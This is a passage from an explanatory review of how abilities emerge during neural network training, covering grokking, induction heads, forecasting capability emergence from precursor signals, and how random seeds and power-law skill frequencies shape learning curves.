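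The other new phenomenon is semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network settles on a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. In at least six, test accuracy rose late but ended at a middling level, 83 per cent in one case. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but did not require it. Many other runs stayed at intermediate levels for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might also have generalised fully with more training.

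Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' million-step division run grokked without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may slightly favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would fit the finding that grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. However, Nanda and colleagues saw grokking on their addition task only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting). The theory also doesn't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

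### Conditions that produce a long delay

These experiments used far fewer examples than language model training does, and repeated them far more often. Nanda and colleagues had about 3,800 training examples and went through them 40,000 times. With the batch size that Power and colleagues normally used, a million steps on the division task is more than 100,000 passes through the training examples. A language model is typically trained on most of its text about once, so it has much less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later.

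The delay also depends on how the network is trained. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. According to Varma and colleagues, it produced grokking on the non-algorithmic tasks by starting training with very large weights, so the network memorised quickly but regularisation took a long time to shrink the weights to a size at which the network generalises.

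Varma and colleagues give another reason to expect smoother changes in large models. In modular arithmetic, one kind of solution forms quickly but is inefficient, and another forms slowly but is efficient. There is nothing in between, so the switch is sharp. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in how fast they form and how efficient they are. Even if each circuit formed abruptly, they would form at different times.

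### Evidence from large language models

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in the initial training of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten evenly spaced checkpoints on samples of training text and on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and science. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on one group of training texts settles and accuracy on related questions rises after a delay that varies from group to group. They found no point at which the model generalised in all areas at once.

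This is weak evidence that the same phenomenon occurs. Li and colleagues count a text as memorised once its loss is low and stable, but in nearly single-pass training the loss can reach that point before the model has trained on the text. They acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. They also group the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time, so a group of late questions will necessarily show a late rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against calling every late improvement grokking.

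OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Li and colleagues found that after the loss on a text had settled, the routes taken by different texts became more alike, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Across checkpoints, these two measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, while training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently. Routing might therefore serve as a progress measure without a full account of the mechanism. But the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of one run, all after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they do not show that routing can give warning of the rise.

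Reinforcement learning gives a clearer example of a sudden gain. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems, and used it to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. In one family of puzzles, the model had to write programs that recognise patterns of coloured tape, using a programming language invented for the study. At first it failed every puzzle in 128 attempts. Rewarding only fully correct programs led to no progress, because the training method learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, and all the attempts failed.

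Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. This soon stopped helping, when fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The rate of fully correct programs stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100 per cent. They observed the same pattern in other models and problem domains.

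Although they call this grokking, it only partly resembles grokking in modular arithmetic, where training accuracy is already perfect during the delay before the network generalises. Here the model's success rate was close to zero even on the training problems, so it had no memorised solution to replace.

Part of the steepness may come from feedback in training, because each improvement gives the model more problems to learn from, which speeds up the next improvement. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the model can learn only from problems with at least one successful attempt. If every attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, on average fewer than one of the 48 problems will have one. At a 1 per cent success rate about 7 will, and at 10 per cent about 39. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the discovery of a key strategy, but this feedback would make the rise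 steeper in any case.

After the partial-credit stage, the model still failed almost every puzzle, but it could now learn from a reward that had not helped the original model learn at all. As in modular arithmetic, the score did not show this important difference, since the two models would have scored almost the same on a test of full solutions. Partial credit was not a reliable sign of a coming jump either. On a harder family of puzzles, it rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

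The choice of earlier training problems also mattered. Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with practice on one of two intermediate sets of puzzles, which were similar in difficulty. After practising pattern matching, the model learned to solve almost all the target puzzles, but after practising numerical comparisons, its success rate stayed low. They recommend tracking problems that a model cannot yet solve separately from easier ones, because an average over both can hide a jump on the hardest.

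## Copying from context: an ability that appears in a short window of training

A language model can pick up a pattern from the text in its prompt and continue it without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is why a few solved examples in a prompt help a model with the next question. Some of the ability comes from a simple copying mechanism, the induction head, which forms within a short window early in training. Unlike the best-known cases of grokking, this happens during the ordinary initial training of language models. Researchers also know which part of the mechanism forms first, so they can test whether its appearance predicts the rest.

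### How the copying works

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A B and must predict the next one. It can find the earlier B and copy the token that followed it, C. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads do this together. An attention head is a component that, at each position in the text, weights the positions so far and gathers information mainly from those with the highest weights.

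The first of the two, the previous-token head, sits in an earlier layer. At every position, it adds a record of the token one step back:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Record of the preceding token | none | A | B | C | A |

The second is the induction head. At position 5, where the current token is B, it searches for an earlier position whose record is B and finds position 3. It then copies the token there, C, which makes the model more likely to predict C next. The induction head relies on records that the previous-token head has already written, so a standard model needs at least two layers to form the circuit.

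The rule works for any tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training, so it is more general than a stored list of common phrases. To detect induction heads, Olsson and colleagues therefore gave each model a random sequence twice in a row. During the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy.

### The window in which it forms

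Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text with its average loss on the 500th. The difference is larger when the model benefits more from the extra context. They tracked it in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) in models with at least two layers. The extra context made the right token at most 1.16 times as likely before the rise and about 1.5 times as likely after it.

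The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training and was nearly the same in small and large models. In the large models, the window came about 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss showed a small bump, a short stretch in which it fell more steeply than before or after. Everywhere else on the curve, improvement steadily slowed. Because the loss is an average, even a small bump indicates a widespread change. A narrower change, such as a new ability in arithmetic, would be too small to see.

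Predictions for individual words changed as the mechanism would suggest. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The marking rule could explain the jump in exact-match arithmetic scores, but it cannot explain this one, because a difference between two average losses has no cutoff. How sudden the jump looks still depends on how often the experimenters saved the model. They saved the small models about every 50 million tokens, so the transition, at around 1 to 3 billion tokens in these models, spans about forty snapshots and looks like a steep climb. They saved the large models each time the number of training steps doubled, so the whole transition lasts about one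 interval between snapshots. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that with only about 15 snapshots per large model, the match in timing between the heads and the jump is weaker evidence.

### What moves the window

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause. For example, the window might be when a model first learns to pass information between layers, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each available position. In their "smeared key" models, the key for position j also contains some of the key for the position before it:

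new key(j) = s·key(j) + (1 - s)·key(j - 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. Since the key now carries information about the preceding token, a model can perform induction with one layer and no separate previous-token head.

With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The induction heads and the jump in in-context learning shifted together, which is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the original coincidence. Removing induction heads from small trained models gave further support, because it eliminated almost all in-context learning in models made only of attention layers. Olsson and colleagues did not run these removals on their full-scale models, and they describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational.

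The timing also depends on ordinary training settings, in a way that researchers can predict quite well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of texts per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per text). They fitted this formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

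U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before the heads form by about 23 per cent. But each update uses twice as many tokens, so the heads form after about 55 per cent more text. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

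The formula predicts when the heads will form, but the data affects whether they form at all. They did not appear when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the stretches of training text contained a naturally repeated pair of tokens. As repetition became more common, the heads developed faster and became stronger, but the point at which they began to form did not change significantly.

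### Gradual parts and a sharp whole

A circuit can appear suddenly even if each of its parts is easy to learn gradually. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a two-layer attention-only model trained on a small artificial task. Each example contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The experimenters assigned the labels at random for every example, so the model could find the answer only in the context.

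The model first learned to choose one of the two labels in its context, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five labels. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then quickly rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained new models in which they held parts of the circuit at their correct values from the start, a method they call clamping. This let them watch the remaining parts develop alone. They concluded that three parts interact:

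- the previous-token head, which records the token one step back
- the matching step, which finds the position with the right record
- the copying step, which carries the label from that position to the output.

When the model had only the copying step left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. The same was roughly true of the matching step. The plateau and sudden drop returned when the model had to learn the matching step and the previous-token head together.

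A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose a network's output is abc, where each number represents one part of the network, the target is 1, and the loss is (1 - abc)²/2. Gradient descent then changes a at a rate of (1 - abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times faster. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others are useful.

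With these invented starting values and very small steps, the output takes about 8 units of time to reach 10 per cent of the target, and only 2 more to reach 90 per cent. When the output reaches 10 per cent, each of the three numbers has already grown to 0.46. If b and c are fixed at 1 from the start, a reaches 90 per cent of its target in about 2.2 units and improves fastest at the beginning.

Exact-match scoring also multiplies several quantities together, but only when answers are marked. The multiplication here happens inside the network, where it also slows the learning of each part.

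Knowing the circuit's parts also helps explain why the transition sometimes comes later. Singh and colleagues found that adding more classes of image delayed it because matching took longer to learn, while adding more labels delayed it because copying took longer. Each part took much less time to learn alone than the full circuit did, so they suggest that experiments on the parts could show how a change in data would affect a long training run.

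Barez and colleagues instead attribute the sharp change to the combined effect of many heads that each develop gradually. Singh and colleagues did find that several induction heads add to one another's effect. But they still saw a sharp transition when they left only one active, so the combined effect of many heads cannot be the whole explanation.

### Stages found after the event

The methods described so far require researchers to know what mechanism they are looking for. The local learning coefficient is meant to detect changes without that knowledge, by measuring how much the weights can vary without noticeably increasing the loss. The nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ (ignoring a logarithmic factor), and the exponent λ is the coefficient.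 For a single weight w with loss w², the region is the interval from -√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the first interval becomes 10 times shorter and the second only about 3 times shorter. A lower coefficient therefore means that the weights can vary more, and researchers also interpret it as a sign of a simpler model.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated this coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the run into five stages at the points where the curve briefly levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the model. The model learned common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer sequences in the second. Previous-token heads developed in the third stage, from about step 6,500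 to 8,500, and induction heads in the fourth, which lasted until about step 17,000. The researchers found no significant matching change for the fifth stage.

Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for matching changes, so their study does not show that anyone could use the coefficient to predict a transition. They leave the question of cause to future work. The evidence from progress measures for grokking is also retrospective, and Barez and colleagues note that this is true of nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs.

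### A forecast for each run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the previous-token head gives usable advance warning of induction. The study is a single-author preprint, and its own experiments use small models. But the test is stricter than most in work on early warnings, because Howe fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new runs.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings, changing only the random seed. Howe counted the ability to copy repeated sequences as present once a model's advantage on those sequences reached 2 nats at two checks in a row. By this measure, the ability appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400, depending on the seed. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues gives the same forecast for all 30 models because it uses only the settings. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six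 of their own set-ups on ordinary text with three seeds each, they found that the timing varied little.

The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10. Howe compared it with an alarm based on the training loss, whose threshold was chosen in hindsight to make that alarm perform as well as possible. For both alarms, the order in which the runs set them off closely matched the order in which the runs gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (identical orderings would give 1).

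The previous-token alarm gave much more warning than the loss alarm. It came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the run up to that point. The loss alarm came a median of 50 steps before the ability appeared, and in at least one run 25 steps after. A high correlation alone is therefore a poor test of a forecast, because an alarm that goes off during the event can still correctly rank the runs by when the ability appeared. The gradual early improvement in copying had almost no correlation with that timing (-0.03).

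Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In the other 15, the ability always appeared within that interval. Without changing the rule, he then tested it on two sets of ten new runs, in what he calls blind tests. For the first set, he made the model wider and the repetition in its training text sparser, and the forecast was right in all ten runs. For the second, he replaced the artificial language with another, and the forecast was right in nine. These are good results, but ten runs is a small sample, and a rule that is right only 74 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting ten out of ten.

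Public models show the same order. Howe examined saved checkpoints from seven training runs in three families of open models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. In every run, the previous-token head formed no later than the copying ability, and usually at an earlier checkpoint. After a billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 had the head but could not yet copy. The five Pythia models, which shared the same batch and context sizes, all gained the ability at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. Public models have too few checkpoints and too little variation to test whether the alarm can forecast differences between otherwise identical runs.

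### False alarms and changed recipes

To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not develop induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original experiment, the alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs with these models. But in that experiment's language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head would not have helped the models trained without repetition to predict it.

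Howe next designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. This made a previous-token head useful even without repetition, and the simple alarm went off in 10 of 10 blocked runs. The alarm had detected the previous-token head, which induction needs but which can also form for another purpose.

A combined alarm that required both the previous-token head and some early copying behaviour at the same check gave no false alarms in these ten runs. In ten runs that did gain the ability, it correctly predicted the order in which they gained it, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen this combination before the test. He had also discarded two earlier versions of the trap language, one because it was unlearnable and models gained nothing by forming the head, and the other because it delayed induction beyond the end of training.

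The fixed interval also failed when the pace of training changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm tended to come about 84 per cent of the way through the time needed to gain the ability. The new rule therefore predicts when the ability will appear by multiplying the alarm time by about 1.19, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. In a third blind test, at another learning rate, the ability appeared within this range in all 5 runs.

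The new rule is more robust but less precise. If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, a range about four times as wide as the fixed interval. Howe has no established explanation for the 84 per cent figure, which may differ for other architectures or abilities.

Forecasting was less reliable in Howe's earlier work on 466 grokking runs, in which networks learned either modular arithmetic or how to classify images of digits. On the images, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but most of this warning disappeared when Howe changed the training method to control the size of the weights. The change disrupted the signals that had helped prevent false alarms.

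On modular arithmetic, no forecasting method could keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. Some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before they generalised. Alarm thresholds fitted to one of the two tasks did not work on the other. Another method, which needed no labelled examples, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test it gave false alarms, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training method.

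The successful forecasts all concern induction, an ability that Howe had named in advance and whose precursor was already known. For most dangerous abilities, nobody has identified such a precursor. Frontier developers also usually have only one full-scale run, so they have no identical runs to calibrate the forecast and no blocked runs to measure false alarms. Howe suggests that developers could create blocked runs by removing the training data an ability depends on, and could repeat the calibration whenever they change the training recipe.

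## Identical training runs that end with different abilities

In Howe's main experiment, every model learned to copy, and the random seed affected only when it learned. For some other abilities, the seed determines whether a model learns them at all. Runs that differ only in the seed have the same design, data and settings, so a developer would regard them as the same model trained twice. Researchers seldom find out how much such runs differ, because scaling studies usually train only one model of each size.

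### Two clusters of scores

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers of many sizes on addition, with 200 random seeds per size. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test used 40, so a model needed a method that worked on numbers longer than those in its training examples. To make this possible, the models wrote their answers from the last digit to the first, and the examples included markers for each digit's position.

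At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. But the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually over most of the range of sizes, as did the average score of those runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each model either has the ability or lacks it, and that scale changes how likely a model is to have it.

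Highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and they immediately formed a separate cluster. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity the task requires. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum. But going from two layers to three increases depth by 50 per cent, so the sudden gain did not come from a small change.

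Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, a measure with no cutoff, and still found two clusters. Exact-match scoring therefore did not create them.

### What one run per size can show

An invented example shows how gradually changing odds can look like a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90, unsuccessful runs score 10, and the share of successful runs grows with model size:

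| Relative size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 34 | 10 |
| 4 | 60% | 58 | 90 |
| 8 | 90% | 82 | 90 |

The average rises fairly evenly, but no model scores near 34 or 58. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 71 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 10 to 90. The jump comes at size 4 in 34 per cent of cases, at size 8 in 23 per cent and at size 2 in 15 per cent, so its position depends largely on luck. In about a quarter of cases, a larger model scores worse than a smaller one.

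Repeating the smallest run a few times may not reveal the ability either. If each run has a one in ten chance of success, ten runs will all fail about 35 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in a counting task, in which models had to write out every number between two given numbers. They trained models with 250 seeds at each size and drew a separate curve for each seed. One seed's curve jumped sharply, while another's was nearly straight. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is a set of random draws, one per size.

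Changes in the odds that a run succeeds can also make performance appear to fall with scale. When Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider without adding layers, average accuracy fell over part of the range before rising again. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded, while average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout.

### Clusters in language models

Training a large language model dozens of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU exam. They repeated this with 80 sets of random weights.

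When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the smaller models split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored roughly at the guessing level or better. The larger model consistently reached that level when the share was only 10 per cent.

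Much of this jump therefore reflects learning to give a valid answer rather than knowledge of the exam subjects. The method also destroys part of a finished network, which disturbs a model far more than an ordinary change of seed. But the experiment shows that a smooth training loss can accompany a split in ability, because the training loss across the 80 runs formed a single smooth peak while the loss on the exam answers fell into clusters.

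In another experiment, the clusters reflected a choice between two rules. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules fit every question in the training data. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary produces correct English.

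The training text also included statements that the models had to repeat, and the experimenters varied their grammar to favour one rule or the other. When 90 per cent of these statements favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on the sentences that distinguish the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent but some scored zero, so the larger models differed more from one another even though each was more consistent. Even when all the repeated statements favoured the correct rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

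An ordinary test would not have detected this difference, because both rules score perfectly on sentences like those in training. The same problem would arise if two training runs of a more capable system produced different rules of conduct that agreed in every situation the developer tested.

### A jump at a different time in each run

The seed can also affect when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. In the repetition task, the prompt contained a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and the model had to supply the missing token.

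Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied between seeds. In the run shown in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The marking rule cannot explain this jump, because the probability is a continuous measure.

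After the first 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Each gap is only 0.7 per cent of the run but covers about two billion tokens of text, so the rise could be gradual within one gap.

Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed between the two checkpoints. They ran the later model on the prompt, recorded how each attention head weighted the earlier positions (its attention pattern), and inserted these patterns into the earlier model one head at a time. They picked the 16 heads whose patterns most raised the probability of the right answer, leaving out heads that had merely shifted attention to the first token. Inserting these 16 patterns together recovered most of the ability. Two of the heads showed the previous-token and copying patterns that make up an induction circuit.

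The earlier model could therefore already use the relevant information once its attention was directed to the right places, but it could not find those places itself. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which may exaggerate how well these heads explain the ability in general. On other prompts for the same task, the jump came at different times. The sets of important heads overlapped by about 23 per cent on average in the largest models, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance.

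Different tests may explain why the timing varied here, when Howe found that five Pythia models gained the ability to copy at the same checkpoint. Howe measured the average advantage on repeated sequences, while Baherwani and colleagues required the correct token to be the model's first choice on one prompt. Baherwani and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of repetition, completing a word that had appeared earlier, which even small models learned fairly early. They suggest that a model may learn a procedure at one time and learn when to apply it at another. If so, the basic copying circuit could form at the same point in each run, while its use on a particular prompt depends on the seed.

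### One row at a time

To study the jumps where they knew the correct attention pattern, Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. Each example began with 16 random bits, x1 to x16, and the model had to predict 16 more. Each output bit depended on three of the input bits, for example:

y1 = (x2 + x7 + x11) mod 2

Each output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each row of a 16-row matrix records which three inputs determine one output. The matrix stayed the same throughout a run, so the model could learn it from the examples.

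The total loss stayed flat for long stretches between sharp drops. When the researchers plotted the loss for each output bit separately, they found that each drop occurred as the model learned one row of the matrix. During one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the correct inputs for that row. With another seed, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

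The steps are so sharp partly because a model that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance. The third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it reverses the answer. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs from 16, and only the correct choice improves accuracy. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct inputs, the model learned smoothly and almost at once.

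Finding the right inputs is harder in longer texts. Baherwani and colleagues also trained models to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depended only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. As the rows grew longer, the loss stayed flat for longer at the start and then fell more abruptly. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned immediately when the researchers directed the models' attention to the right cells.

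Models with more attention heads generally learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it early. This might explain why larger Pythia models succeed more often, but the researchers tested the idea only on the artificial tasks and acknowledge that it may not extend to more complex abilities.

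### Stable averages and different answers

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 new Pythia models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues later studied. The paper describes training as largely stable. Models of the same size had similar average scores on multiple-choice tests and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers. Both were runs of the 410-million-parameter model in which the training loss suddenly spiked.

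This does not contradict the random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found, apparently in the same fifty runs. Average scores can be stable even when individual answers differ, as in the experiments of Summers and Dinneen. Suppose that each model has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. The models' average scores would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 percentage points, but on about half the questions, one of any two models would be right and the other wrong.

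The real models agreed more than this. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was about 0.5 by the end of training. On a test with four options and 25 per cent agreement by chance, two models with that kappa would give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

An unusual average is also a poor predictor of particular abilities. All ten of the largest models learned the repetition task, presumably including the two outliers, while some smaller models with normal averages did not. The seed in these runs changed both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text, so the results do not show which caused the differences.

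The two outliers' weights developed unusually long before their test scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size, then used these to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the outliers departed from this sequence. Even so, the researchers could not reliably predict a run's final performance until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, 84 per cent of the way through training.

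When applied to complete runs, the method explained 99 per cent of the variation among the ten largest models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula was based on five states and fitted to only ten runs, two of which were outliers. Among the models with 160 million parameters, which had no outliers, the method explained only 3 per cent of the variation.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy differed widely between seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the starting weights varied. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 in three runs, and describes this as consistent with the low noise expected from large batches. But the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from -0.3 to +0.9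 points across the same seeds. Three runs are also too few to rule out rare failures, since a failure that occurs in one run in ten would be missing from all three about 73 per cent of the time.

### Disturbances smaller than a new seed

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether image networks that diverged after a tiny disturbance early in training differed in more than their weights. Two networks can have different weights but do exactly the same computation if their neurons are in a different order, so the researchers looked for a reordering that would match the disturbed network to the original. The best one they found did not reduce the barrier in loss between the two. A better matching method might succeed, though they think this is unlikely.

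Earlier and larger disturbances also made the final networks differ more in how they represented the same images internally. Averaging the outputs of the original and disturbed networks usually gave higher accuracy when their internal representations differed more. This suggests that the two networks made different mistakes, even though they performed about equally well on their own. One kind of fine-tuned image model did not show this pattern.

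Kwok and colleagues did not look for abilities that one copy had and the other lacked, so their results do not show that changing one weight could move a run from the low cluster to the high one in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. That still seems likely, given how much the one-bit change in Summers and Dinneen's experiments altered the final networks.

Developers can make training less sensitive to such disturbances. In the image experiments, larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a slower initial increase in the learning rate helped, while weight decay and the Adam optimiser made training more sensitive. Combining the wider network with the slower increase helped more than either alone, but a disturbance at the very start still led to a distinct solution.

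## How many sudden gains can add up to a smooth loss curve

In the linear-map experiment of Baherwani and colleagues, the total loss fell in visible steps because the model had only 16 rows to learn. A language model learns far more than 16 things. If each one lowers the average loss only slightly, and the model learns them at different times, the steps may be too small to see. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a quantitative theory. They assume that a network's knowledge comes in units, such as a fact or a procedure, each of which the network either has or lacks entirely. They call these units quanta, which roughly means "skills".

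### Five hundred puzzles in one dataset

To show that the idea can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset from 500 separate puzzles, which they call multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position identifies the puzzle. The other 100 bits are random. Each puzzle uses its own fixed set of three positions among those 100, and the bits there determine the answer by the same odd-or-even rule as in the linear-map experiment.

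The frequency of the k-th most common puzzle is proportional to k^(-1.4), so the second appears about 38 per cent as often as the first, and the 500th about 1/6,000 as often.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on this mixture. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common puzzle to the rarest, and the average loss across all puzzles fell smoothly, close to a power law. They saw the same pattern when they varied the width of the network or the number of training examples. Each puzzle had a rough minimum network size, above which networks learned it. The results for width were noisier, possibly because a network's starting weights affect which puzzles it learns.

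### From power-law frequencies to a power-law loss

The smooth curve follows from two assumptions. The first is that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^-(α+1), where α is a positive number. The second is that the network learns skills in order of frequency. Suppose also that each prediction depends on one skill, and that learning a skill always lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After the network has learned n skills, the reducible loss (the part that training could still remove) comes from all the skills it has not learned:

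remaining loss ∝ (n+1)^-(α+1) + (n+2)^-(α+1) + (n+3)^-(α+1) + ...

When n is large, this sum is close to the area under the curve x^-(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^(-α)/α. The remaining loss is therefore proportional to n^(-α), a power law. With α = 1, the shares are:

| Skills learned | Reducible loss left | Share of the original removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
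| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

The 101st skill matters for about one prediction in 17,000. When the model learns it, the loss on those predictions drops all at once, but the average loss over all text falls by only 0.006 per cent of its original reducible value. That drop is too small to distinguish from the ordinary noise of training, so the total loss curve cannot show when the model learns a rare skill.

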